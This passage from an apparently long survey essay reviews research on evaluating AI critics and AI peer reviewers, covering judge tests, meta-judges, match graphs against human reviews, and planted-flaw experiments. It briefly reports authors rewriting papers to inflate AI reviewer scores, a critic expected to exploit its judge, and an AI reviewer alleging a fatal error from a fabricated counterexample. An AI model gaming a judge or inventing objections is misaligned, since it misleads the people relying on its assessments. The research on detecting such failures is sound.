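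A second check is to change the text in ways that shouldn't matter and see whether the score changes. The Qwen judge passed this test, but the rewrites used weren't designed to raise the score. Baumann and colleagues tested rewrites closer to what an ambitious author would do. They gave a model a paper and an AI review of it, and asked the model to rewrite the paper without any new experiments. Over 24 combinations of prompts and models, the AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 on a ten-point scale, and the rewrites cost about 25 cents a paper. Most of the changes were stylistic, such as more hedging and more words like "robust", though some rewrites added interpretations that the paper's results didn't support.

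The same thing could happen to critiques if developers trained a critic to earn high scores from a judge. The researchers who trained the Qwen judge expect a critic to find many ways to exploit that judge's weaknesses. Neutral paraphrases are therefore too easy a test for a judge that will be used in training. Such a judge should also be tested on rewrites meant to raise the score without improving the argument.

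Paraphrasing also needs a check against human ratings, because judges can share a weakness that paraphrasing exposes. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), five recent language models agreed with one another on about 90% of verdicts. A prompt change that reversed one model's verdict also reversed another's 30% of the time, compared with 10% for changes that hadn't affected the first. If a change moves two judges in the same direction, their agreement afterwards isn't evidence that they are right, even if they come from different companies.

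Neither check tests whether the judge's scores depend on the position. An easy way to test this would be to pair each critique with the wrong position and score it again. A's score should fall sharply when the position is replaced with a memo about office furniture. If D's score stays the same, either D is generic or the judge is rating the prose.

Some researchers add a *meta-judge*, a model that checks other judges' scores and reasons. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) surveys the methods. In one, several models score each judgment and discard those below a threshold, which improved precision by over 15% on a benchmark of judges. In another, the meta-judge compares two judgments twice, in opposite orders, because models often favour whichever comes first or last. But a meta-judge is also a language model and may share the judges' biases,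 which Silva and colleagues list among the unsolved problems. One study they cover found meta-judges about as biased as single judges overall, though modestly less affected by order.

### People's verdicts on judges' critiques

The remaining check is to have people read what the judges write. Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) did this in *Counsel* for judges of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. The agents handled customer requests for a simulated shop or analysed data. Three model judges checked each step for errors and explained their verdicts. Professional data scientists then gave each alleged error one of three labels.

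| Judge | Right step, right reason | Right step, poor reason | No error there | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 250 (58%) | 112 (26%) | 68 (16%) | 430 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 157 (35%) | 109 (24%) | 187 (41%) | 453 |
| Qwen3-235B | 148 (60%) | 68 (27%) | 32 (13%) | 248 |

The middle column is the most useful for studying critiques. Across the three judges, 844 critiques correctly identified a faulty step, but 289 of those, about a third, gave a poor reason. All 844 would have counted as successes if the only test were whether the judge found the faulty step. These open models are weaker than the best current judges, so the proportion may well be lower now, but reasons still need to be checked separately from verdicts.

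With more reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B raised far fewer false alarms and found more real errors. Qwen3 had almost the same precision (the share of critiques that were fully correct) as GPT-OSS-120B at high reasoning effort, but it found about 40% fewer real errors with the right reasons, so precision alone is not enough to compare them.

The labels are fairly reliable: three annotators who labelled the same 15 agent runs reached an alpha of 0.78, far above the values for the datasets of criticisms of scientific papers. Whether an agent called the wrong tool is a more definite question than what a reviewer's doubt implies for a paper. The annotators could also see how each run ended, while the judges saw only the steps so far, so some of the false alarms may have been reasonable suspicions at the time.

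Pisupati and colleagues found no significant sign that judges were more lenient towards agents from their own family. That is mildly reassuring about favouritism, but it is little evidence about shared blind spots, because annotators looked only at errors that a judge had reported. If a judge and an agent both misinterpreted the shop's refund policy, the judge would report nothing and no annotator would see the mistake. An audit of model judges should therefore include a random sample of the work they passed.

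Counsel doesn't measure how much an error matters, either. The judges were instructed to report any error, including an unnecessary step, so a critique as minor as B could get the best label. To audit judges for engagement, annotators would need a fourth question, about whether the task would have succeeded without the error.

### Listing the premises before judging

A judge is less likely to misidentify a critique's target if it has a list of what the position claims and assumes. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) presents GAAR, a system that produces such lists automatically. GAAR extends the method *ReviewScore* used for reviewers' arguments to arguments of any kind, including fallacious ones.

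In GAAR, as in *ReviewScore*, a language model rebuilds the argument and a separate program checks the logic, but GAAR's model first looks for fallacies. One example argues that abortion should be allowed because contraception is, and both prevent a potential human being from developing. The model flagged a possible false equivalence in this argument. The program also deletes premises that no proof uses, in this case a remark about the morning-after pill. The model then checks the result for accuracy, completeness and unnecessary premises.

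The model's first attempt failed the accuracy check because its unstated premise was about anything that prevents a potential human being from developing, which would also cover celibacy. Its second attempt limited the premise to contraception and abortion, and passed. The correction matters for judging critiques because a critic who brought up celibacy would have refuted the first version, which the author may never have meant.

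Every GAAR reconstruction in the test was logically valid, compared with 81% for GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning effort with an ordinary prompt. On faithfulness, meaning how well a reconstruction keeps to the original argument, a model judge preferred GAAR to the older method in 79% of the comparisons that weren't ties, but to GPT-5.2 in only 51%. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also the model inside GAAR, so it was grading its own work against GPT-5.2's. A human check supported 89.5% of the judge's choices, which is good but not enough to establish which of the two is more faithful when the result is so close.

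Ryu and colleagues ran GAAR on 2,850 arguments, and on average 41% of the premises in a reconstruction were unstated. Some of these are trivial links that the system added to make the logic work. But a judge that compared critiques only with the stated text would be unable to match many legitimate criticisms to a premise. A reconstruction of the memo should include the unstated premise that the harm from wrong answers is tolerable, and the judge could then match critique F to it.

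A list of premises doesn't show how much the conclusion depends on each one. Suppose GAAR wrote the memo's last step as "if the assistant is about 96% accurate and staff liked it, the company should deploy it". The proof would then need both reasons, and refuting the staff's opinion would break it as completely as refuting the accuracy estimate. If GAAR instead wrote a separate conditional for each reason, either reason would be enough to prove the conclusion. The program would keep the staff's opinion in both cases, since it deletes only premises that no proof uses. The loss test depends on how much support would remain, and the judge still has to estimate that for itself because formal validity is all or nothing.

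It seems best to produce the list before the judge sees any critique. A model that reads C first could easily add "the assistant never errs" to the memo's unstated premises, which would make C appear to engage the memo.

Some evidence suggests that practice at reconstructing arguments makes models better judges. Ryu and colleagues trained small models on GAAR's output and then on several tasks involving arguments. The task closest to judging a critique was predicting whether a rebuttal would change the mind of the person it answered. On this task, the training on GAAR's output raised accuracy from 53.8% to 56.0% for one model and from 53.3% to 56.7% for another. The gains are small, and people change their minds for reasons other than the quality of a rebuttal. A more direct test would give the same judge LMCA's critiques with and without a list of each position's premises, and compare its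 ratings with the experts'.

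## AI reviews compared with the priorities of human reviewers

Peer review leaves a record of what people thought mattered. At big machine-learning conferences, several reviewers criticise a paper, the authors reply, and an *area chair* writes a *meta-review* explaining the decision. Researchers can compare an AI review of the same paper with this record to see whether the AI raised the points people treated as important and gave them similar weight.

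The comparison takes little extra work because the human work is already done. It also shows more than whether the AI and the chair reached the same verdict. But it makes human priorities the standard, and a chair may reject a paper for reasons that don't challenge the claims its argument depends on.

### When two criticisms count as the same

*What Makes a Good AI Review?* (Jin, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison. It uses a *match graph*, which lists the criticisms from the human record on one side and the AI's on the other, with lines joining those that match.

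Each human criticism has a severity (fatal, major, moderate or minor) and a label for how the chair treated it after the authors replied, for example as a decisive blocker, as resolved, or as an acceptable limitation. Each AI criticism also has a severity, and a flag if the AI treated it as *decisive*, meaning a sufficient reason to reject the paper.

Two criticisms match exactly if fixing either one would also fix the other. If this works in only one direction, the match is partial. Criticisms that share a topic but concern different defects are "related" and don't count as matches. Jin calls a human criticism without a match a "miss" and an AI criticism without a match a "phantom". The name "phantom" can mislead, because such a criticism may identify a real fault that the reviewers overlooked.

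Suppose a committee reviews the customer-service memo and approves it, while an AI reviewer submits critiques A, B, D and F and recommends rejection.

| Committee's criticism | Committee's final treatment | AI's criticism | Match | Decisive for the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test questions came from the manual | Resolved | A: Questions came from the manual | Exact | Yes |
| Nobody estimated the cost of wrong answers about refunds | Accepted limitation | F: Cost of wrong answers | Partial | No |
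| The company's products have changed since the test | Accepted limitation | None | Miss | |
| The memo doesn't name a supplier | Not mentioned | None | Miss | |
| None | | B: Only 12 staff asked | Phantom | Yes |
| None | | D: Be more thorough | Phantom | No |

F is a partial match because an estimate for all wrong answers would satisfy the committee, but an estimate for refunds alone wouldn't satisfy F.

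Jin reads such graphs at five levels, each of which can expose a fault that the level before it would hide.

| Level | Question | Answer for the memo |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Did the AI reach the official verdict? | No |
| 1 | How many human criticisms did it find, and how many of its own are phantoms? | 2 of 4, and 2 of 4 |
| 2 | Do these figures differ between accepted and rejected papers? | One memo can't show this |
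| 3 | Did it treat the right criticisms as decisive? | No, it flagged two and the committee none |
| 4 | Did it find the criticisms that stayed important after the authors' reply? | 1 of 1 resolved, 1 of 2 accepted limitations |

The main statistic at Level 3 is the *false decisive rate*. If the AI makes $N$ criticisms of accepted papers and flags $D$ of them as decisive, the rate is

$$\text{FDR} = \frac{D - E}{N}.$$

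$E$ is the number of flags that Jin excuses because the authors had fixed the fault only in their reply, leaving it in the version the AI read. The rate for the memo is 2/4, or 0.50. If the manager had answered A in a meeting without changing the memo, Jin would excuse that flag and the rate would be 0.25.

The denominator includes every criticism, decisive or not, so an AI can lower its rate by adding trivial ones. Adding four trivial remarks, none of them flagged, would also bring the rate down to 0.25, but the manager would still face the same two false alarms.

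The rate applies only to accepted papers, which Jin treats as having no decisive blockers. If the committee had rejected the memo over the refunds, the AI would have found the only blocker but also flagged two other points as decisive. It would have engaged the memo on what the committee thought was its weakest point, but misjudged what to emphasise.

### Finding the blockers and overrating the rest

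Jin applied this method to 48 papers on AI safety and alignment from three conferences in 2025 and 2026. Half had been accepted and half rejected. The human record contained 670 criticisms, of which 79 were decisive blockers, or about three for each rejected paper.

Four public systems reviewed the papers. One uses a single prompt. The reviewer from the AI Scientist, a system for automating research, criticises and revises its own draft. OpenAIReview works through a paper in stages, and MARG divides the work among several agents. Two ran on both Claude Opus and the much older GPT-4o, which made six configurations in total. Each configuration reviewed every paper three times. The last column of the table shows the false decisive rate multiplied by the average number of criticisms per accepted paper.

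| System and model | Human criticisms found (rejected papers) | Decisive blockers found (rejected papers) | False decisive rate (accepted papers) | False decisive flags per accepted paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, Opus | 44% | 68% | 49% | 5.4 |
| AI Scientist, Opus | 44% | 65% | 36% | 4.2 |
| OpenAIReview, Opus | 17% | 22% | 37% | 2.8 |
| Single prompt, GPT-4o | 25% | 26% | 25% | 1.3 |
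| AI Scientist, GPT-4o | 22% | 37% | 55% | 2.6 |
| MARG, GPT-4o | 27% | 31% | 10% | 1.1 |

Five of the six configurations flagged between 25 and 55% of their criticisms of accepted papers as decisive. They flagged a similar share on rejected papers (for the single prompt on Opus, 49% on accepted papers and 52% on rejected ones), so authors would learn very little from being told that a fault was decisive.

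MARG's false-alarm rate was far lower than the others', at 10% compared with 25% for the single prompt on GPT-4o. But MARG wrote about twice as many criticisms as the single prompt, so authors still received nearly as many false alarms. Jin also found that less severe criticisms diluted MARG's rate, which rose to 28% when only each review's three most severe criticisms were counted.

The second column of figures matters more for engagement than the false decisive rate. The single prompt and the AI Scientist on Opus found about two-thirds of the decisive blockers and a smaller share of the criticisms that the authors had resolved (68% against 48% for the single prompt), so they evidently did more than list faults at random. MARG and the single prompt on GPT-4o found resolved criticisms slightly more often than blockers.

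Two of Jin's cases show how little a review's verdict reveals about whether it shares the human reviewers' concerns. On one rejected paper, the AI Scientist and OpenAIReview both recommended rejection, but the AI Scientist found all three of the chair's objections to the paper's content, while OpenAIReview found only problems with notation. On an accepted paper about a benchmark for AI research, OpenAIReview correctly recommended acceptance, but its six criticisms were about numbers and notation, and none matched a human criticism. The single prompt's review wrongly recommended rejection, but it discussed the small scale of the tasks and whether the paper overclaimed what they measured, as the human reviewers had.

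Some of the overrating occurs when an AI review turns a doubt into a denial. A human reviewer wrote that one paper's main measure "lacks formal validation of its estimator", a moderate problem that the authors later resolved. The review from the single prompt on Opus stated that the estimator "does not approximate the theoretical quantity it claims to measure" and treated this as fatal. Both criticisms target the same claim, but the human said only that the authors hadn't shown it to be true, while the AI review called it false. In van Laar and Krabbe's terms, the AI review took on a burden of proof that the human had avoided.

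The exact rates are less reliable than the overall pattern. Most of the systems don't say which of their criticisms are decisive, so a language model inferred this from the headings and tone. The single-prompt system always writes a section on potential reasons for rejection, and Jin's procedure treats that heading as a sign that a criticism is decisive. A system that has to fill such a section will write something even when the paper is excellent, much like the model that Saunders and colleagues required to criticise perfect answers. But the heading can't fully explain the rate, which was 49% with Opus and 25% with GPT-4o under the same headings.

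Models also extracted and matched the criticisms. After a second model checked the matches, about 88% of the labels on a held-out set were correct. The most common error was labeling a match exact when one criticism included an extra request, such as statistical tests in addition to more benchmarks.

The strictness of the matching rule matters more than these errors. In a sample of 219 matches, counting only exact ones gave a recall of 15%. Adding partial matches raised it to 33%, and adding related ones as well raised it to 41%. A statement that an AI "found a third of the reviewers' concerns" therefore means little unless the matching rule is also given.

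### Expert critiques of economics papers

A second comparison uses papers from economics and the social sciences. The Unjournal is an organisation that pays experts to evaluate working papers in public. Its managers condense the experts' comments into a list of main issues and label each one "necessary", "optional but important" or "unsure". *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) compares these lists with issues that a model identified from a single prompt.

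The model raised nearly all the experts' main issues on some papers, but on others it missed important ones or raised issues that weren't on the list.

These results are preliminary. According to an online supplement, *Results*, GPT-5.2 Pro both wrote the issues and judged whether they matched, so the judge may share the critic's faults. People are now checking the matches by hand, and Klotzbücher and colleagues report that the early checks agree with the model's scores.

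*Coverage* is the share of the experts' issues that the model matched with a quality of at least 30%. Suppose the experts list five issues and the model's best matches for them have qualities of 90%, 40%, 35%, 0 and 0. Coverage is then 60%, though the average match quality, which the supplement calls weighted coverage, is only 33%. Neither measure gives more weight to the issues labelled "necessary", so a model that found all the optional ones could score well.

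The supplement defines *precision* in one place as the share of the model's issues that match an expert's, and in another as the share that are substantive rather than generic. An important fault that only the model identified would lower the first share and raise the second. The supplement warns that a low score may not mean the model's issues were irrelevant, since a manager may have left an expert's point off the list.

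### Which parts of a paper get attention

Matching criticisms one by one takes a lot of work. It is simpler to sort them into categories and check whether people and models distribute their attention in the same way. Shin, Tang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mind the Blind Spots* for 676 papers rejected by ICLR. They took strengths and weaknesses from the meta-reviews, because these contain the points that influenced the decision, and filled in details from the individual reviews.

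Each point got two labels. The *target* is what it concerns, such as the method, the theory or an experiment. The *aspect* is the quality at issue, such as validity, novelty, clarity or impact. A model assigned the labels, which agreed well with those of two of the researchers (kappa 0.81 for targets and 0.79 for aspects).

The eight AI reviewers, all from 2024 and early 2025, concentrated on technical validity and rarely criticised a paper for lacking novelty. Shin and colleagues compared the pairs of labels from the AI reviews of each paper with those from the human record, and the best AI reviewer had an F1 of only 0.37. The AI reviewers wrote about as many strengths as weaknesses, whatever the paper, while the experts wrote roughly twice as many weaknesses as strengths.

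A model can learn how often experts raise each kind of criticism without learning which papers deserve it. Shin and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on their data, and its overall distribution of attention was by far the closest to the experts'. But its F1 was 0.31, lower than the 0.35 of ordinary GPT-4o. If a fifth of the experts' criticisms concern novelty, a model can match that figure by criticizing novelty in any fifth of its own, regardless of which papers they address.

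The labels are also too broad to measure engagement. A, B and D would all count as criticisms of an experiment's validity, so a reviewer who raised D would match one who raised A. Shin and colleagues suspect that human and AI reviews differ more than the reported figures show, because two criticisms with the same labels can make quite different points.

The gap in novelty matters to a conference but is less relevant to measuring engagement. "Others have done this before" is a good reason not to publish a paper, but the paper's findings may be just as well supported. Unless the paper's conclusion includes a claim to be new, the objection doesn't challenge anything the conclusion depends on. Jin's decisive blockers include both kinds of objection. One of the three that the AI Scientist found was that the paper's method merely extended existing ones. Another was that a supposedly general defence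 had been tested on only two language models, which directly challenges the paper's conclusion.

### Well-argued criticisms of minor claims

Yang and colleagues also sorted criticisms into categories, but some of their categories describe how a reviewer argues. Besides the 600-paper experiment with expert instructions, they compared human reviews of 11,560 ICLR 2025 submissions with reviews by Gemma 3, a fairly small open model.

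They used the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, which separates a *claim* from the *data* offered for it, the *warrant* that connects the two, the *backing* for that warrant, and any *rebuttal*, which deals with exceptions or counterarguments. Their structure score runs from 1 for a bare claim to 5 for a criticism that includes a rebuttal.

The gaps were almost the same as in the smaller experiment. People aimed more of their criticisms at *higher-order* matters, such as a paper's contribution, assumptions or limitations, while Gemma's criticisms were more explicitly structured. Most of the difference in structure came from warrants, which are statements of why a fact is a problem and which Gemma included more often. The differences were about the same for accepted, rejected and withdrawn papers.

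Gemma labelled its own reviews as well as the human ones, which could have biased the comparison. Yang and colleagues repeated it with a second model, Qwen3, as both reviewer and labeller, and most of the main differences kept the same direction. Qwen3 also agreed with a human auditor much better than Gemma did about which criticisms contained reasoning (kappa 0.73). Both models are far weaker than the best current ones, so the size of the differences may have changed.

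It would be a mistake to treat the structure score as a measure of engagement, as two critiques of the memo show. Suppose a critic develops B like this:

- *Claim*: The memo doesn't establish that staff like the assistant.
- *Data*: The manager asked only 12 people.
- *Warrant*: A sample that small can easily misrepresent a department.
- *Backing*: Textbooks on survey methods warn about exactly this.
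- *Rebuttal*: The manager may say that the 12 were chosen at random, but that wouldn't make the sample any larger.

The long criticism scores 5. A second critic writes only "The test questions aren't typical of customers' questions", which scores 1. Yet the short criticism has a centrality of about 0.65, and the long one about 0.07. The extra reasoning makes the long criticism more convincing, but it doesn't make the staff survey more important.

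Structure has some value because a developed argument is easier to check than a bare assertion, and a warrant shows an author which assumption to dispute. But a labeller can score structure without reading the paper under review, as is also true of Wachsmuth and colleagues' local dimensions.

Combining structure with the type of target doesn't solve the problem. Yang and colleagues called a criticism "expert-like" if it concerned a higher-order matter and gave at least some reasoning. In the 600-paper sample, 9% of the human criticisms and 12% of Gemma's met that definition. When the prompt told Gemma to review like an expert, its share rose to 38%, about four times the human share. Yang and colleagues call this "formal amplification" because the instructions mostly strengthened the outward form of expert criticism.

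The expert instructions made the reviews less useful in another way. Of the human reviewers' questions to authors, 44% pointed to a specific revision or next step, compared with 36% of Gemma's under ordinary instructions and 31% under the expert ones. By the settlement test, Gemma's questions under the expert instructions sounded more probing but gave authors less idea of what would answer them.

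### When the human record is wrong or incomplete

All these comparisons use human judgements as a reference, and those judgements are noisy. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. In both years, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

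Noisy decisions weaken the assumption that accepted papers contain no decisive blockers. If a different committee had rejected one of Jin's accepted papers, an AI criticism that now counts as a false alarm might have counted as a hit. Noise also makes the accepted and rejected papers more alike in quality, so it would be less surprising that the AI reviewers flagged similar shares of criticisms in both groups. Jin reduced the problem by choosing papers with unambiguous decisions, and 15 of the 24 accepted papers had been selected for special presentation. It seems unlikely that these papers had five fatal faults each, as the output from the single prompt on Opus implied.

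Reviewers also miss things. In the study by Kim and colleagues, one human reviewer raised only about 26% of the points that another reviewer of the same paper had raised. Suppose that every reviewer has the same independent chance of noticing each valid point. That chance would then be about 0.26, and three reviewers together would notice

$$1 - (1 - 0.26)^3 \approx 0.59,$$

or about 59% of the valid points. The assumptions are crude. Serious faults are probably easier to notice than minor ones, so the reviewers' list should be more complete where it matters most. Even so, a human list can easily omit a good criticism.

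How far such omissions lower an AI's measured precision depends on how many of its unmatched criticisms are valid. Let $m$ be the share of an AI's criticisms that match a human one, and $v$ the share of the unmatched ones that are valid. If all the matched criticisms are valid, the AI's true precision is

$$m + (1 - m)v.$$

On Jin's accepted papers, about 51% of the criticisms by the single prompt on Opus had a match, compared with about 17% of OpenAIReview's. If none of the unmatched criticisms were valid, these would be the true precisions, 34 points apart. If half of the unmatched criticisms were valid, the precisions would be about 76% and 59%, and the gap would halve to about 17 points.

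Jin had two annotators examine 200 unmatched criticisms, and a person settled their 19 disagreements. Jin concluded that many of the criticisms were legitimate concerns that the human reviewers hadn't raised, but there is no percentage to put in the formula. Even a percentage might not apply to the systems in the table, because the criticisms came from a different AI reviewer. The share of legitimate criticisms probably also varies between systems. On one accepted paper, OpenAIReview used a fabricated counterexample to allege a fatal error in a proof, while the single prompt's unmatched criticisms were mostly plausible.

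A criticism can be legitimate without engaging the paper. B was unmatched in the memo's match graph, yet an auditor would rightly call it legitimate. An audit of unmatched criticisms should therefore also assess how much each one would weaken the paper's conclusion if it were right. Experiments with planted flaws avoid part of this problem because the researchers know in advance what is wrong.

Another solution is to have experts judge every criticism, whether or not anyone else raised it. Kim and colleagues asked 45 scientists to do this for 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers, most of them from *Nature Communications*. The scientists spent 469 hours rating whether each criticism was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence. Of GPT-5.2's criticisms, 60% passed all three tests, compared with 48% of those from the human reviewer the scientists rated highest on each paper.

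The comparison somewhat favours the AI reviewers, which could raise at most five points each and so could leave out their weakest, while the human reviews averaged nearly nine. A point also counted as "significant" if addressing it would meaningfully improve the paper, which is a broader test than whether the conclusion depends on it. Still, the result shows that human reviewers' lists are a poor upper limit for AI reviews.

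About a quarter of the AI criticisms had no similar human criticism, a much smaller share than in most of Jin's configurations. The two studies differed in fields, models and matching rules, so their figures can't be compared directly. We also can't assume the unmatched criticisms were all good ones that people missed, since 40% of GPT-5.2's points failed at least one of the scientists' tests.

The scientists supported Jin's main finding about weight without relying on any chair's decision. They often complained that the AI reviewers were too critical of minor issues, which Kim and colleagues list as one of three weaknesses behind most of the AI reviewers' incorrect criticisms. The other two were a poor grasp of a subfield's methods and losing track of material in long papers and their supplements. Either could lead an AI to object that something is missing when the authors had supplied it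 or didn't need to.

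## Experiments with known flaws and with repairs

Suppose the manager had taken the test questions from customers' calls, and the memo said so. Before the memo goes out for review, somebody changes that sentence to say that the questions came from the manual. Critique A is now the right answer, and no committee is needed to establish this, because the person who made the change knows which sentence is wrong and how much of the argument depended on it.

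A *planted flaw* is an error that researchers put into a text on purpose. It gives a firmer basis for judging critiques than opinion does, because researchers can establish where the flaw is and how much it matters before any critic reads the text. They have to work out how much it matters, though, and some large studies recorded where each flaw was but not what depended on it.

### The first critique models and what followed

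Researchers used problems with known answers from the start. Saunders and colleagues' study included arithmetic and logic problems with clearly defined answers, as Recchia and colleagues recount. Its critiques also helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries, but this figure reflects only the number of flaws, and the extra ones may have been minor.

McAleese and colleagues' 2024 CriticGPT study addressed part of this problem with separate ratings for inserted bugs caught, nitpicks and invented problems. In the edited memo, A would catch the planted flaw, B would be a nitpick and E would be an invented problem. A critic that listed every conceivable fault would do well on the first rating and badly on the other two.

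Recchia and colleagues thought that the early tasks were too simple to show whether critiques would help with problems that need expertise, so they built FindTheFlaws. Its five datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, a constructed language. Experts checked long solutions to difficult questions and marked the specific errors. Some of the flawed solutions had fooled a model. For others, the team had a model introduce a flaw, and experts reviewed the result and sometimes rewrote it.

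FindTheFlaws focuses on errors serious enough to make the final answer wrong. This nearly guarantees that the errors matter to the conclusion, which is rare in this literature. Experts still outperform the best models of early 2025 on some of the tasks.

The marked errors also help researchers explain failures that they couldn't explain from a verdict alone. In a *debate*, two models argue for different answers before a weaker judge. If the judge's accuracy falls on harder questions, the judge may be struggling, or the debaters may have learned that a specious objection wins as often as a true one. Recchia and colleagues point out that researchers can tell these explanations apart only if they know the real flaw.

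### How many planted flaws AI reviewers catch

By late 2026 researchers were planting flaws in whole papers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve reviewing systems on 30 recent preprints with 357 planted errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026) added a methodological or statistical flaw suited to the field to each of 200 articles from 20 leading journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Brian and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on reports of clinical trials. The Russian science journalist Гоменюк (2026) describes their preprint in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*.

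| Study | Material | Planted flaws | Share caught, worst to best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 15 astrophysics papers | 177 | Under 3% to 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 15 machine-learning papers | 180 | Under 3% to 81% |
| Litvak | 10 psychology papers | 100 | 30% to 71% |
| Hamroun | 200 journal articles | One per article | 17.0% to 60.5% |
| Brian and colleagues | Clinical-trial reports | 14 types | 53% to 99% |

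The ranges are wide partly because the systems differ. The results under 3% came from two small open models trained for reviewing. The 99% result came from Opus 5.5, which is much newer than anything Zubeldia and colleagues or Litvak tested.

Instructions also affect detection rates, but more for some models than others. Zubeldia and colleagues ran three models on the astrophysics papers, first with a one-sentence request for a referee report and then with 978 lines of detailed instructions. The detection rate rose from 12% to 37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 37% to 53% for Claude Opus 4.7, but barely changed for GPT-5.5, from 60.5% to 61.3%. A low score in one of these studies may therefore be due to a minimal prompt as much as to the model's limited ability to find flaws.

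Tools helped find errors that a model couldn't identify by reading the paper alone. With the long instructions, Opus 4.7 caught 79% of the numerical errors in astrophysics papers, and 91% when it could also write and run programs. Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, Skepthical, which has to fetch and read cited papers, caught 47% of the false statements about cited astrophysics papers, while no other system exceeded 27%. Skepthical's advantage disappeared on the machine-learning papers, apparently because the models had already learned that literature.

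The other reason for the wide ranges is that researchers choose different flaws, which can change the average detection rate a lot. Litvak's first set was so easy that the models caught nearly everything, and it took several rounds, with more deletions of important text, to make the errors hard enough. The gap between Brian and colleagues' 99% and Hamroun's 60.5%, both from October 2026, is therefore weak evidence about which models are better critics. Comparisons between systems within one study are much safer.

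Deletions were the hardest errors to catch. Together, the systems Litvak tested caught 93 of the 100 errors, and the seven they missed were all deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements about preregistration and the assurance that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. No system asked for them, though a careful reviewer might well have, since authors who try many measures and report only the successful ones can produce an impressive result by chance. Like F, such a criticism is about something missing from the paper, so it can't point to a specific sentence.

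### The price of a high detection rate

A system can catch more planted flaws just by writing more. Litvak counted the comments as well as the catches, which makes it possible to calculate how many planted errors each system caught per hundred comments:

| System | Comments on ten papers | Planted errors caught | Caught per 100 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 512 | 71 | 14 |
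| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 704 | 66 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 227 | 52 | 23 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 200 | 36 | 18 |
| Reviewer3 (a commercial tool) | 125 | 30 | 24 |

The tool that finished last had the best yield. The winner wrote about 51 comments per paper, of which roughly seven concerned planted errors. The other 44 or so aren't necessarily wrong, because the original papers had faults that nobody had catalogued, but an author who must answer every comment would have to deal with them too. Pooling the systems' comments would give the author even more to answer. The eleven systems that Litvak lists wrote 3,641 comments in total, or about 364 per paper, though many must have been duplicates.

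Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms directly, by also having each system review a clean copy of every paper. Most systems had a false-positive rate below 10%, and mathematical objections were the main source of error. This is encouraging, but the rate covers only definite allegations. A model first set aside any point that was tentative or open to interpretation, so D would not have been counted, and B would not have counted as a false positive because it is true. The rate measures how often a reviewer alleges something false, but not how much of the review is worth reading.

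People miss planted flaws too. Гоменюк gives a human detection rate of about 27% for the clinical-trial errors, a figure that presumably comes from an earlier study of 607 reviewers. Brian and colleagues reused that study's test papers and added trials published in 2026 with the same 14 types of error, in case the models had memorised the older papers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites a large machine-learning conference where one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw.

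These comparisons are unfair to people in one respect, because ordinary reviewers also have to judge whether the work is new and worth publishing, and may stop looking for errors once they have enough reasons to reject it. Li accepts that spotting errors is a strength of AI but objects that the clinical-trial experiment has little in common with typical reviewing in the life sciences. This objection limits what the 27% shows about the value of human reviewers. It matters less when the method is used to test a critic, since a critic that can't find a known fault in an argument is unlikely to be much use for finding unknown ones.

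### The same paper with its reasoning intact and broken

A critic may also appear to catch a planted flaw by accident. Suppose that an AI reviewer writes "The test questions may not be typical" about the edited memo. This looks like a hit, but some reviewers write that about every test. To find out, researchers need to run the same reviewer on the unedited memo. If it raises the point in a share $h$ of its reviews of the broken version and a share $f$ of its reviews of the intact one, the flaw itself accounts for only

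$$h - f.$$

A reviewer with $h = 0.70$ and $f = 0.65$ has a detection rate of 70%, but the flaw made a difference in only 5% of its reviews. D would have the same rate on both versions, so its difference would be zero.

Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, built an experiment on this kind of comparison. They describe a paper as a hierarchy in which methods produce results, results support conclusions, and conclusions support findings. A finding is sound only if all its conclusions are sound and together support it, and the same rule links each conclusion to its results. They assume that every element is necessary. In the terms used for premises, all the support is linked, so breaking any part should make the finding unsound. A paper with three independent experiments for one conclusion wouldn't fit this model, because two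 would still support the conclusion if the third failed.

A language model extracted this hierarchy from each paper, ranked the findings by their relevance to the paper's goal and damaged the support for the most important one. It did so at three levels:

| Level | Change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Claims more than the conclusions support | A method that beat certain baselines now "outperforms all existing models" |
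| Conclusion | Adds something that the experiments didn't show | A 5% gain in accuracy acquires an unsupported 7% gain |
| Result | Weakens a number that a conclusion relies on | A consistency score of 0.907 becomes 0.807 |

The memo's version of the last change would be to turn 480 into 380 and leave the 96% alone.

Rewording a paper can change its review even if the argument stays the same. Dycke and Gurevych therefore made harmless versions as well, with British spelling, active sentences turned into passive ones, small language errors or a different layout. For any feature $m$ of a review, such as its score, the effect of the broken reasoning is

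$$\overline{(m_{\text{broken}} - m_{\text{original}})} - \overline{(m_{\text{reworded}} - m_{\text{original}})},$$

where the bars mean averages over papers. If broken reasoning lowered the average score by 0.5 but rewording alone lowered it by 0.4, only 0.1 would be due to the reasoning.

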